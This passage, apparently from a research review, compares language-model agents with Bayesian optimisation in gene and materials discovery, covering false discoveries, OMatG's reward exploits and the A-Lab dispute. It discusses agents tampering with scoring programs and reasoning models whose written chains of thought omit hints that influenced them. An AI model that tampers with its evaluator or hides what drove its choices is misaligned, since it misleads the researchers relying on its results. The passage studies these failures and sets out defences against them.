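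An acquisition rule then turns these two numbers into a choice. One of the most common rules is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, b, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

EI = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and φ is the height of the normal curve.

Suppose the best score so far is 1.0. Candidate P has a mean of 0.90 and a deviation of 0.30, so z is −0.33 and

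EI = (−0.10 × 0.369) + (0.30 × 0.377) ≈ 0.076.

Candidate Q has a mean of 1.02 and a deviation of 0.02, so z is 1 and

EI = (0.02 × 0.841) + (0.02 × 0.242) ≈ 0.022.

Q has an 84% chance of beating the best score, and P only 37%. But when P beats it, the margin is about 0.21 on average, compared with 0.03 for Q, so the rule selects P to be tested first. After the test, the program refits the Gaussian process with the new score, which changes the predictions for similar candidates.

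### A test that found no effect

The best-known shuffled-score test comes from biology. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that chooses which genes to disable in a cell to find "hits", genes whose loss strongly changes some measured trait. The paper reports that the agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predicted relevant genes 21% better than Bayesian optimisation.

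Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, ran the same agent without its external tools on five gene datasets. It chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, from more than 18,000. They repeated every campaign five times with real feedback and five times with shuffled feedback. Averaged over the five datasets, the number of hits was:

| Language model | Real scores | Shuffled scores |
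|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

None of the three models did better with real scores than with shuffled ones. Choosing 640 genes at random would yield about 30 hits. Qwen did no better than that, so it showed no sign of useful prior knowledge either. Claude clearly beat chance even with shuffled scores, so its advantage must have come from prior knowledge.

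Gupta and colleagues also compared the two small models with a Gaussian process and with linear UCB, a simpler model whose acquisition rule adds a bonus for uncertainty. The better of these two methods beat the small-model agent in nine of ten cases. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such methods consistently outperform language-model agents, but in their own results Claude found more hits than either method on three of the five datasets. On a fourth, the Gaussian process found 148 hits and Claude found 59.

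### Tests that found an effect

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on the same kind of problem. The test used 20 screens, experiments in which researchers had altered thousands of genes with the editing tool CRISPR and recorded the hits. The models chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. The hidden-score version showed them which genes they had already chosen but not which were hits. The figures are enrichment factors, the number of hits relative to random choice.

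| Language model | Hits shown | Hits hidden | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 12% |

All five models did worse without the results, so they were using them, but the drops were small. Without any feedback, Gemini still found more than four times as many hits as random choice. Prior knowledge may look especially strong here because Edwards and colleagues kept only screens on which Gemini had already shown some ability to predict hits.

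Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) report a bigger effect in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, based on 800 replicated experiments with microscope images of treated cells. An agent that received feedback made 53.4% more discoveries than one that relied on its training alone.

### How models react to new data

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined both how well the models performed and how they used the data. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on seven datasets, including ones on metal catalysts and molecules for organic solar cells. Each campaign had ten batches of three to ten experiments.

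The experiment used three versions of each prompt to measure the effect of prior knowledge. The first gave the real chemical names and properties. The second replaced most of the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept the properties. The third described the same search in terms of cars, animals and trees. Compared with the third version, the first helped about as much as one extra batch of data on average. The 95% interval ran from −0.2 to 2.6 batches, so the benefit is uncertain.

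No language-model set-up beat the best statistical method on average, although the language models did better on the solar-cell molecules and a set of self-assembling peptides. The comparison is slightly unfair to the language models, because Akke and colleagues picked the best statistical method for each dataset after seeing the results.

The researchers then checked whether the models gave new data the right weight. If an agent believes there is a 60% chance that a certain ligand is the best, its estimate after the next batch should still be 60% on average. If the agent expected the figure to rise, it should already have raised it. A second language model estimated these beliefs from the written reasoning. Strong beliefs tended to weaken and weak ones to strengthen, which indicates that the models were overreacting to each batch. The first batch moved their beliefs about three times as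 much as later batches did.

The models also chose candidates close to those already in the prompt, a tendency that Akke and colleagues call context-stickiness. They tested the cause by removing past results from the prompt and letting the agent learn from them only through a statistical tool. The agent then explored more uncertain candidates, but its performance did not clearly improve, because local search works well on some of the datasets.

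### Why the results differ

Akke and colleagues suggest that context-stickiness could explain the shuffled-score result. Shuffling leaves the same candidates in the prompt, so an agent that stays close to them will search the same region whatever their scores. This explanation is plausible but untested. It would also partly support the conclusion that agents learn little from their scores, because it implies that the scores barely affect where they search. When an agent's beliefs change as data arrive, the list of candidates could be causing the change as well as the scores. Repeating the belief measurements with shuffled scores would separate the two effects.

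The choice of test probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Shuffling the scores should hurt performance at least as much as hiding them, yet the study that found no effect used shuffling. According to Edwards and colleagues, Wainrib and colleagues also randomised the hits in their control runs and found that real feedback helped sufficiently capable models.

Chance may explain part of the difference between the older and newer results. Across the five gene datasets, a rough 95% interval for the effect of real scores on Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs from five fewer hits per dataset to three more. An 8% benefit, typical of the newer study, would be about four more hits, just outside that interval. The older campaigns were also half as long, with four rounds after the first results arrived, so the benefit had less time to build up.

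Newer models may also be better at using feedback, which would fit Wainrib and colleagues' finding that sufficiently capable models benefit from it. Age alone is not a good explanation, because GPT-4o, an older model, did use scores on an easier task. In LLMatDesign, it needed more than twice as many edits to reach a target band gap when its prompt no longer recorded the outcome of each edit. This comparison is close to a test with hidden scores. Moving one number towards a target by small edits is far easier than inferring which of 18,000 genes resemble a few dozen hits.

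The most likely explanation is therefore stronger models combined with longer campaigns. The newer gene results also show that a language model can use its scores even when most of its success comes from prior knowledge.

### Five language models against expected improvement

The most careful comparison for materials is *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026), from the Japanese research institute RIKEN. It used three datasets of materials that other researchers had already measured. Each search began with one known result. The method then picked one candidate at a time and received its measured value, until it found the best candidate in the pool.

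There were four tasks:

- **Kerr rotation:** how much a magnetic film rotates the polarisation of reflected light (921 mixtures of iron, cobalt and nickel)
- **Coercivity:** the magnetic field needed to demagnetise a film (the same 921 mixtures)
- **Yield strength:** the stress at which a steel starts to deform permanently (312 steels)
- **Electrostrain:** how much a ceramic changes shape in an electric field (81 ceramics)

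Each figure is the average number of picks needed to find the best candidate, so lower is better. The averages are over the same 25 starting points, except for random choice, which uses 1,000 starting points.

| Method | Kerr rotation | Coercivity | Yield strength | Electrostrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 462.5 | 448.1 | 159.3 | 39.9 |
| Expected improvement | 8.4 | 91.8 | 42.7 | 18.5 |
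| Gemma 4 31B | 31.3 | 209.9 | 44.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.1 | 195.2 | 48.2 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 45.7 | 289.9 | 50.4 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.5 | 258.2 | 53.3 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 110.6 | 236.3 | 87.6 | 13.9 |

Every language model beat random choice on every task. Expected improvement had the best average on three tasks, but three of the language models beat it on the electrostrain task.

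Expected improvement was clearly better on the two magnetic tasks, where it needed less than half as many picks as any language model. For the steels, its lead over Gemma was only 1.4 picks, and the standard deviation between runs was more than 20, so the lead could be due to chance. DeepSeek's lead of 4.6 picks on electrostrain could also be due to chance.

The statistical baseline's electrostrain result also depended on which features it received. With all 15 available features, expected improvement needed 37.3 picks, almost as many as random choice. Demir and colleagues therefore gave it only the eight composition features, which halved the number of picks, while the language models received all 15.

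Another version of the steel task left out any mention of materials and called the features x₁, x₂ and so on. The models could no longer use prior knowledge of steel, but they still beat random choice in nine of ten configurations. This suggests they were learning from the scores. A shuffled-score test would make the case stronger, because a model could also beat random choice with a fixed habit, such as favouring large numbers. Restoring the names improved the average in eight of the ten configurations, so prior knowledge helped too.

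All five models have open weights, and Demir and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and told them to answer with a single number. Larger commercial models that reason at length might do better. The pools were also very small, whereas the original search for ceramics with high electrostrain considered about 605,000 compositions, too many to fit in a prompt.

### The order of the list

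In these searches, each prompt listed all the remaining candidates in random order. A candidate's position was therefore unrelated to its quality, but it still affected the models' choices. On the steel task, DeepSeek almost never chose a candidate beyond the first 100 positions in a list of 312.

Demir and colleagues measured this position bias by dividing the list into 150 equal sections and comparing how often the model chose from each section, q, with an even spread, u:

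D = Σ q log(q/u)

D is zero if the choices are spread evenly. A model that chose evenly from the first third of the list and never from the rest would have a D of log 3, or about 1.1. On the steel task, DeepSeek had a D of 1.47, and the other models ranged from 0.75 to 1.36.

One remedy is a tournament in which code splits the candidates into groups of 20, the model picks a winner from each, and the winners compete until one remains. Position then matters much less. A list of 20 can fill only 20 of the 150 sections, so a model that chose every position equally often would still have a D of about 2.0. The five models had values between 2.04 and 2.13.

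Tournaments cut DeepSeek's average from 110.6 to 16.9 picks on Kerr rotation and from 87.6 to 32.9 on the steels, ahead of expected improvement. But Gemma got worse on the steels, from 44.2 to 78.1 picks, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly worse than random choice on coercivity. Shorter lists can remove the bias and still lead to worse choices, because a model that sees only 20 candidates at a time has less information about the rest of the pool.

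### Combining a language model with a statistical one

Language models are strongest before any data arrive, and statistical models improve as data accumulate, so it makes sense to use them in that order. Edwards and colleagues did this with AssayLoop, in which a language model chooses the genes for the first three rounds and a small neural network, AssayFormer, chooses them for the remaining seven. They trained AssayFormer on 1,349 earlier screens to predict which genes to test next from the results so far.

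| Method | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 4.81 |
| AssayFormer alone | 4.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then AssayFormer | 5.67 |
| BioBO (Bayesian optimisation) | 2.59 |
| Probability-of-Hit (statistical model) | 2.41 |

The combination found about 18% more hits than either part alone, relative to random choice. BioBO and Probability-of-Hit, which learned only from the current screen, did far worse than the language model. The handover worked well with a network trained on more than a thousand similar campaigns, but few areas of materials science have records of that many. A handover to an ordinary Gaussian process might help much less.

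Sheng and colleagues used the same order for synthesis. Fei and colleagues did the reverse in their robotic laboratory, where the language model chose from an optimiser's suggestions.

Demir and colleagues tested this reverse order on their own tasks. They used expected improvement to shortlist 2 to 16 candidates, and the language model picked one. The results were about the same as picking from the shortlist at random. The language model might help in a real laboratory if it has information the optimiser lacks, such as which powders react with the container, but this would need its own test.

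Gupta and colleagues proposed another hybrid, LLMNN, in which the language model names five promising genes or molecules and code fills the rest of the batch with their closest untested neighbours. They report that LLMNN matched or beat the statistical methods. On the 20 CRISPR screens, however, its enrichment factor was only 2.39. All five language models in the hidden-score test did better than that when they could see their hits. Akke and colleagues found that giving the models a statistical tool made them explore more but did not reliably improve their results.

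### What a new system should report

A good score at the end of a campaign cannot show whether the agent learned anything, so developers should also report controls. Each control should change one thing and keep the budget and starting data the same.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Real scores against shuffled and hidden scores | Whether the agent benefits from feedback |
| Real names against neutral labels | How much prior knowledge helps |
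| The agent against random choice | Whether the search works at all |
| The agent against expected improvement | Whether a cheaper method would do as well |
| The same candidates in a different order | Whether position affects the choice |
| A hybrid against each of its parts | Whether the combination adds anything |

*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a protein study, is well designed to test which kind of feedback matters. A language model adjusts the settings of a prediction program. One version receives a detailed report on the program's errors, while another receives only an accuracy figure. A third receives the report without the menu of allowed settings, to check whether the menu was guiding the model. Further controls use fixed acquisition rules with no language model.

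The number of runs matters as much as the choice of controls. Results on the steel task had a standard deviation of about 25 picks across starting points. By the usual formula, 25 runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 20 picks between methods. Detecting a difference of 5 picks with the same probability would take nearly 400 runs per method, although fewer may be enough if the methods are compared on the same starting points.

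Hundreds of physical campaigns are impractical for any laboratory, but a laboratory can run a smaller version of the shuffled-score test on its existing records. Researchers take the history of a finished campaign as it stood midway, swap some of the scores, and ask the agent several times for its next proposal with both the original and the altered history. This takes a few calls to the language model and no experiments. The test can show whether the scores affect the agent's choices, but researchers still have to test the proposals to find out whether the scores improve those choices.

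## How errors in the evaluator become false discoveries

An agent that makes good use of the evaluator's scores will also follow them when they are wrong. Every evaluator makes errors, and a search keeps the candidates with unusually high scores, so it tends to keep candidates whose scores were raised by error. This can produce a false discovery in four ways.

The simplest route to a false discovery is chance. If an evaluator's errors are random, some candidates score higher than they should, and these are overrepresented at the top of a long list. A search can also drift into a region where the evaluator predicts badly and overrates many candidates in the same way. Or the objective may be incomplete, so that a candidate meets every stated requirement but lacks something that nobody thought to specify. PerovAgent's drift towards halogens came close to this. Finally, an agent that can change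 the scoring program or its stored results may tamper with them. Only this fourth route requires the agent to act on the scorer itself.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose each candidate has a true merit t, measured from the average of all candidates, and the evaluator adds an independent error e, so the score is s = t + e. Both are normally distributed around zero, t with standard deviation τ and e with standard deviation σ. A high score could come from an excellent candidate with a small error or from a good candidate with a large one. Given a score s, the probability of a true merit t is proportional to

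exp(−t² / 2τ²) × exp(−(s − t)² / 2σ²)

The first factor favours merits near the average, and the second favours merits near the score. Their product is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where t/τ² = (s − t)/σ². Solving for t gives

expected true merit = s × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When a candidate scores above the mean, the fraction of its lead that is real is, on average, the variance in true values divided by the total variance in scores. If errors account for half of the total variance, the candidate's true value is, on average, only half as far above the mean as its score.

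The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), so with τ = 0.10 the winner looks like this:

| Standard deviation of the errors | Winner's score | Winner's expected true merit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

With a noisier evaluator, the winning candidate has a higher score but a lower true merit, and a longer search also widens the gap between the two. If the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest-scoring of 10 candidates would have a score of about 0.22 and a true merit of 0.11. Searching 1,000 candidates instead of 10 doubles the winner's true merit, so the extra evaluations are worthwhile, but it also doubles the overestimate.

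Under these assumptions, the candidate with the highest score is still the best one to pick, though its true merit is likely to be lower than its score. Rare, very large errors do more damage. If the evaluator wrongly adds 1.0 to the score of one candidate in every 1,000 on average, a search through 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one such candidate. That candidate would almost certainly get the highest score, even though its true merit would be about average.

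The derivation also assumes that the candidates were chosen without looking at earlier scores. In a closed loop, an overrated candidate becomes a parent or an example in the next prompt, and the candidates derived from it are likely to share its error. The errors are then no longer independent, and those in the search's results can be much larger than the formula predicts.

### Five exploits by a crystal generator

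*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of drift in unusual detail. The researchers trained OMatG, a neural network that generates crystals, rather than a language-model agent. They used reinforcement learning, which changes the network's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

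OMatG starts with atoms in random positions and no elements assigned. It moves the atoms in small steps and, along the way, gives each atom an element. In every round of training it generated four groups of 16 crystals, and each crystal was compared with its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training made the choices behind above-average crystals more likely and the others less likely. A full run produced 48,000 crystals over 750 rounds and took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

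Prakash and colleagues first rewarded OMatG for producing crystals that moved little when an MLIP relaxed them. OMatG learned to produce crystals that barely moved but had implausible energies. The group then rewarded low formation energy. Over 350 rounds, the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, and the share containing ytterbium rose from 1% to 73%. Fluorides bind strongly, so their formation energies were low, but the median crystal was 1.08 eV per atom above the hull because other combinations of the same elements were far more stable. Low formation energy was therefore an incomplete objective, and LLMatDesign's second task used it too.

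The third version rewarded a low energy above hull, with no lower limit. OMatG shifted to a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions that the potential, UMA, placed far below its own hull. They appeared so far below it partly because of an error in UMA and partly because few competing compounds are known in that family. Prakash and colleagues capped the reward at the hull, so that a crystal predicted to lie below it earned no more than one on it.

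OMatG then drifted towards compounds of oxygen and fluorine, which also easily look stable because they have few competitors in the reference data. The share of crystals with fluorine rose from 11% to 59%. With a penalty for departing from the original network's choice of elements, it still rose from 12% to 60%. Prakash and colleagues solved the problem by ignoring any crystal with fewer than 12 reference compounds on or very near the relevant part of the hull, which meant setting its advantage to zero. The fluorine share then fell to 7%.

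Ignored crystals received a reward of zero, while poor crystals on well-referenced hulls received a negative one, so training pushed OMatG away from the poor crystals but not from the ignored ones. Over a run, the ignored share grew from 19% to 58%, almost entirely because of single-element crystals. One was magnesium in a face-centred cubic packing. No chemist would call it a new material, but it passes all three tests because it lies close to the hull and matches nothing in the batch or the database.

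This also happened with a second version of OMatG, trained on the larger Alexandria database. Before reinforcement learning, it produced no single-element crystals that passed all three tests. After reinforcement learning without a guard, it produced 104 per 1,000. Prakash and colleagues finally penalized every single-element crystal, and the problem almost disappeared.

### What remained after the guards

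For a crystal whose composition is not repeated too often in its group, the final reward is

reward = stability + creativity + 0.4 × diversity

The stability score is zero at the hull and falls by 0.1 for every 0.1 eV per atom above it, down to −1. Single elements also score −1, as do crystals more than 0.1 eV below the hull, which Prakash and colleagues treat as failures of the potential. The creativity score is 1 for a crystal that is new and unique, and the diversity score rewards compositions that make the batch more varied.

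They tested the results with LeMat-GenBench, a benchmark by Betala and colleagues. Each method submitted 2,500 crystals. The second column counts the unique, novel crystals that at least two of three potentials placed no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. The fourth is calculated from the published shares and includes only crystals with at least 12 reference compounds. The last counts unique, novel crystals on or below the hull, which is a stricter test.

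| Method | Passed | Single elements | Passed, well referenced | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMatG before training | 336 | 7 | 263 | 8 |
| Best 2,500 of 47,795 untrained samples | 192 | 0 | 192 | 72 |
| Trained without the single-element guard | 939 | 502 | 344 | Not given |
| Trained with every guard | 1,138 | 4 | 871 | 7 |
| Chemeleon2 | 915 | 9 | 843 | 36 |
| Chemeleon2 with the new reward | 1,093 | 0 | 1,070 | 52 |

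Without the single-element guard, the number of apparent discoveries nearly tripled, but the number of well-referenced ones rose by less than a third. With every guard in place, the number of well-referenced ones more than tripled, which is a real gain by the benchmark's standard. Generating more crystals and keeping the most stable ones did not reproduce this gain, because most of those crystals were already known.

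Chemeleon2 is another published generator trained by reinforcement learning. Prakash and colleagues conclude that OMatG with direct control over the elements performs best overall. It does have the best headline count, but on well-referenced hulls its lead over the published Chemeleon2 is small enough to be due to chance, and Chemeleon2 trained with the new reward clearly outperforms both.

Training also failed to increase the number of crystals that passed the stricter test, which was 8 before and 7 after. This is because a new crystal 0.07 eV above the hull already scores 0.93 before the diversity bonus, so closing the remaining gap adds little reward. Sampling the untrained network many times was a better way to find new crystals on the hull, and it produced 72.

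The reward and the benchmark both use UMA and hulls built from the same reference data, and both credit novelty and uniqueness. Training raised the pass rate from 13.4% to 45.5%. When Prakash and colleagues removed the creativity term, the pass rate still reached 39.3%, so about 80% of the gain did not depend on rewarding novelty directly.

DFT was the only check that played no part in the reward. On well-referenced hulls, DFT and UMA agreed on whether a crystal was within 0.1 eV of the hull in 63 of 67 cases, drawn from several versions of the generator. For the final version, they agreed in 20 of 22 cases. In one of those 20, both methods put the crystal above the limit (0.101 eV by UMA, 0.283 eV by DFT), so DFT confirmed 19 of the 21 crystals that UMA had accepted. This is good evidence that the final generator was not mainly exploiting errors in UMA.

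DFT agreed with UMA on 19 of 21 crystals that had few reference compounds, but this agreement is weak evidence about whether the crystals are stable. The DFT hull lacks the same competing compounds, so DFT can confirm a crystal's energy and still make the same error about its stability.

There may also be a sixth exploit that the guards do not cover, which is to combine similar metals. The average formation energy of OMatG's crystals rose from −0.73 eV per atom before training to −0.06 after, and 19 of the 22 crystals checked with DFT contain only metals, such as ErNd₇SmTm. Similar metals gain or lose little energy when they mix, so the hull is shallow and almost any sensible arrangement of them lies within 0.1 eV of it. Such metals also tend to share positions in the crystal at random, so the ordered structure OMatG proposed might never form. Prakash and colleagues do not discuss this possibility,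 and their DFT calculations would not detect it.

### What carries over to a language-model loop

The rates in this study do not apply to language-model agents. PerovAgent used a model with fixed weights and had 200 evaluations per campaign, so its scores created far less optimization pressure than the 48,000 rewards used with OMatG. The exploit involving ignored crystals also depended on how this training method compares crystals within a group.

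Language-model agents, however, use the same kinds of MLIP, hull and novelty test, and their memories and populations also favour whatever has scored well. A language model knows some chemistry and might decline to submit repacked magnesium as a discovery. LLMatDesign's charge-unbalanced CdZn₂SiSe₄ showed that designers should not rely on that.

A false score can spread further in a language-model loop because the model turns scores into written lessons. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work on molecules, warns that an error in a written decision can lead to an invalid calculation, a compute-intensive simulation or a physical experiment.

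Safeguards that work for one generator may also fail for another. Chemeleon2's reward ignores the number of elements in a crystal. This hardly matters for Chemeleon2, because the part of its network that assigns elements seldom produces a single-element crystal. When Prakash and colleagues used the same reward to train OMatG, which can use any elements, single-element crystals made up 4.1% of those that passed, compared with 1.0% for Chemeleon2. A team should therefore retest its evaluator if it changes its language model or lets the model write whole structures instead of small edits.

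### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known physical case is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In November 2023, its developers claimed in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days (Chemistry World, 2024).

The corrected paper *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab as a combination of several programs with one job each, so it was not a general language-model agent. One model, trained on published recipes, chose starting powders by comparing the target with known materials, and another chose the temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders and measured the product by X-ray diffraction. Two more models identified the crystals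 from the diffraction pattern and estimated how much of each was present. If the target made up no more than half of the sample, a separate algorithm chose a new recipe.

The last step of the analysis was an automated Rietveld refinement. It calculates the diffraction pattern a proposed mixture of crystals would produce, then adjusts the mixture and the crystal structures until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so it simulated them from structures in the Materials Project. Those structures are always ordered, with one element in each position, but in real crystals two metals often share positions at random.

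Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections soon after publication. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues then set them out in a formal critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 36 compounds that A-Lab had classed as full successes, including two made with human help, and found at least one of four kinds of error in 35 of them.

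| Error | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the metals were ordered, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound had already been reported | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how the most common error arose. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which should produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21°. The measured pattern had no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are known to mix in any proportion, and the size of the crystal's repeating cell changes steadily from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The cell in A-Lab's sample measured 4.203 ångströms, which corresponds to a nickel share of

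(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26.

The sample had the intended composition of Mg₃NiO₄, in which one metal atom in four is nickel, but it was almost certainly a mixture that chemists had studied for years.

In other cases, diffraction could not have settled the question. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered forms of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They had to recover the diffraction data from published figures, and they do not claim their own fits are definitive.

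Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the project, had replied to Palgrave's first comments in December 2023. He offered more data, which VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes as evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. Chemistry World reported that he accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

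In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked the new analysis. The paper now reports 36 successes from 57 targets, and "inorganic" has replaced "novel" in its title.

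The correction and the critique conflict less than they seem to, because they use different criteria. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in either an ordered or a partly disordered form. Leeman and colleagues ask whether the sample contained the ordered crystal that would have been new. A sample of disordered Mg₃NiO₄ is therefore a successful synthesis by the first criterion but not a discovery by the second. The evidence that A-Lab could make most of its targets has largely held up, but the claim of more than 40 discoveries has not.

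A-Lab's false discoveries came mainly from an incomplete objective. The system checked each sample for the target material but did not test whether known materials could explain the diffraction pattern equally well. Leeman and colleagues argue that any claim of a new material needs this second test, because so many materials are already known.

Repeated attempts at a target can make a false success more likely. A-Lab tried 353 recipes on 57 targets, about six each. Suppose the analysis wrongly reported success for 5% of failed samples, with independent errors. Six failed attempts at one target would then have a 26% chance of producing at least one false success (1 − 0.95⁶), and the loop would stop at the first one because the target would appear to have been made.

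### Which remedy blocks which route

No single safeguard covers all four routes.

| Remedy | Luck | Badly predicted regions | Incomplete objective | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty | Helps | Helps if the uncertainty estimate is sound | No | No |
| Held-out evaluator | Helps | Helps if its errors are different | Only if it measures what was missing | Can expose it |
| DFT on the finalists | Helps | Catches MLIP errors but not gaps in the hull | Rarely | Can expose it |
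| Blind repeats | Helps with random errors | No | Rarely | No |
| Read-only scorer | No | No | No | Blocks it |

An uncertainty penalty lowers a candidate's score when the evaluator's estimate is uncertain. The formula for expected true merit is one way to calculate the reduction. With τ = 0.10, a candidate that scores 0.40 with an error deviation of 0.10 has an expected merit of 0.20. One that scores 0.30 with a deviation of 0.03 has an expected merit of about 0.28 and is the better choice. The penalty fails when a wrong score has a low estimated uncertainty, as when Hart and Pursley's eight potentials all gave the same wrong answer.

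The penalised score also conflicts with expected improvement, which favours uncertain candidates. A campaign can combine them by using expected improvement to choose what to test and the penalised score to choose what to announce.

A held-out evaluator scores the winners but never guides the search. If its errors are independent, the score it gives the winner equals, on average, the winner's true merit, which is 0.23 in the noisiest example above. It loses this advantage once the agent sees its scores, because the search can then select for its errors too.

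DFT can serve the same purpose for candidates found with an MLIP, and it can also change which one is selected. In the same example, checking only the top 20 of the 1,000 candidates with an exact method and choosing the best of them would raise the expected merit from 0.23 to roughly 0.30. Checking all 1,000 would give 0.32. Real DFT is not exact, but this still suggests that a small number of slow calculations can recover most of what a noisy surrogate loses. Where the hull has few reference compounds, it is better to use those calculations on the missing competitors, as Prakash and colleagues recommend. It also helps to run some of the checks early, while there is still budget to change the search.

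Blind repeat measurements suit laboratory work. Averaging four independent measurements halves the standard deviation of the error, which turns the example's 0.10 case into its 0.05 case. Researchers have to make a fresh sample for each repeat and report every result, because keeping only the best would bring back the selection effect. Whoever analyses the patterns should not know which material each sample was meant to contain. Mixing in a few samples of known materials would show how often the analysis reports a false discovery.

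A read-only scorer lets the agent submit candidates and read the results but not change the scoring program or its records. Every campaign should have this simple precaution, but it does not stop an agent from exploiting the reward through the candidates it submits. OMatG could only output crystals, and it still found five ways to exploit its reward.

An incomplete objective is the hardest error to guard against, because the designers have overlooked the missing requirement. In practice, they find it by examining what the search produces. Prakash and colleagues tracked the elements in OMatG's output and the number of reference compounds for each crystal. In one guarded run, they also set an alarm in advance that would go off if any one family of poorly referenced compounds grew too large, but the alarm never went off.

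Once someone finds a fault in the evaluator, every candidate accepted because of that fault needs to be rechecked. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) recommends storing each score with its candidate and the identity of the evaluator that produced it, which would make those candidates easy to find.

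## What an agent's record shows about its reasoning

People also read an agent's records to learn why it chose a candidate and whether its reasons were good. This is harder than tracing a score to its evaluator, because the reasons a model writes down may have little to do with how it made the choice.

### Rationales, explanations and computations

Suppose an agent is looking for a solid that lithium ions can move through easily. It proposes replacing the chlorine in Li₃YCl₆ with bromine and writes that the larger bromide ions will widen the path for lithium. The score improves, and the agent writes that the wider path lets lithium move more easily. The two statements look alike, but the agent wrote the first before it had the score and the second afterwards.

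The statement the agent writes before the score is a rationale. The agent could not adjust it to fit the result, so if it includes a prediction, the result can count against it. A long series of correct predictions is good evidence that the agent's ideas are useful, which is why PerovAgent had to test its principles on new molecules. A single correct prediction is much weaker evidence for the reason behind it, because the result may have another cause. For example, bromide could also help by making the crystal softer.

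The statement the agent writes after the score is an explanation, and it will nearly always fit the result. The agent could have explained a worse score just as fluently. The explanation is best treated as a hypothesis for the next experiment, as the chemists working with Discovery did when they tested the possible causes it gave for the battery molecule's poor reversibility.

The language model produced both the choice and the rationale by turning a prompt into text through billions of arithmetic operations. It may have picked bromine because similar compounds appeared in its training data, and then added a plausible reason. Reading the rationale more closely cannot show whether this happened.

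An agent's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that led to its choice, and how much this matters depends on the reader's purpose. A chemist can test the agent's claim that bromide widens the path even if that idea played no part in the choice. But someone who wants to know whether the agent is exploiting the evaluator, or what it will do next, needs the written reasoning to reflect the computation behind its choices.

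### Does written reasoning reflect the choice?

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In a common test, they add a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

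A materials prompt contains many unintended cues. In Demir and colleagues' searches, a candidate's position in the list affected whether the model chose it, and a rationale about ion sizes would not reveal that effect.

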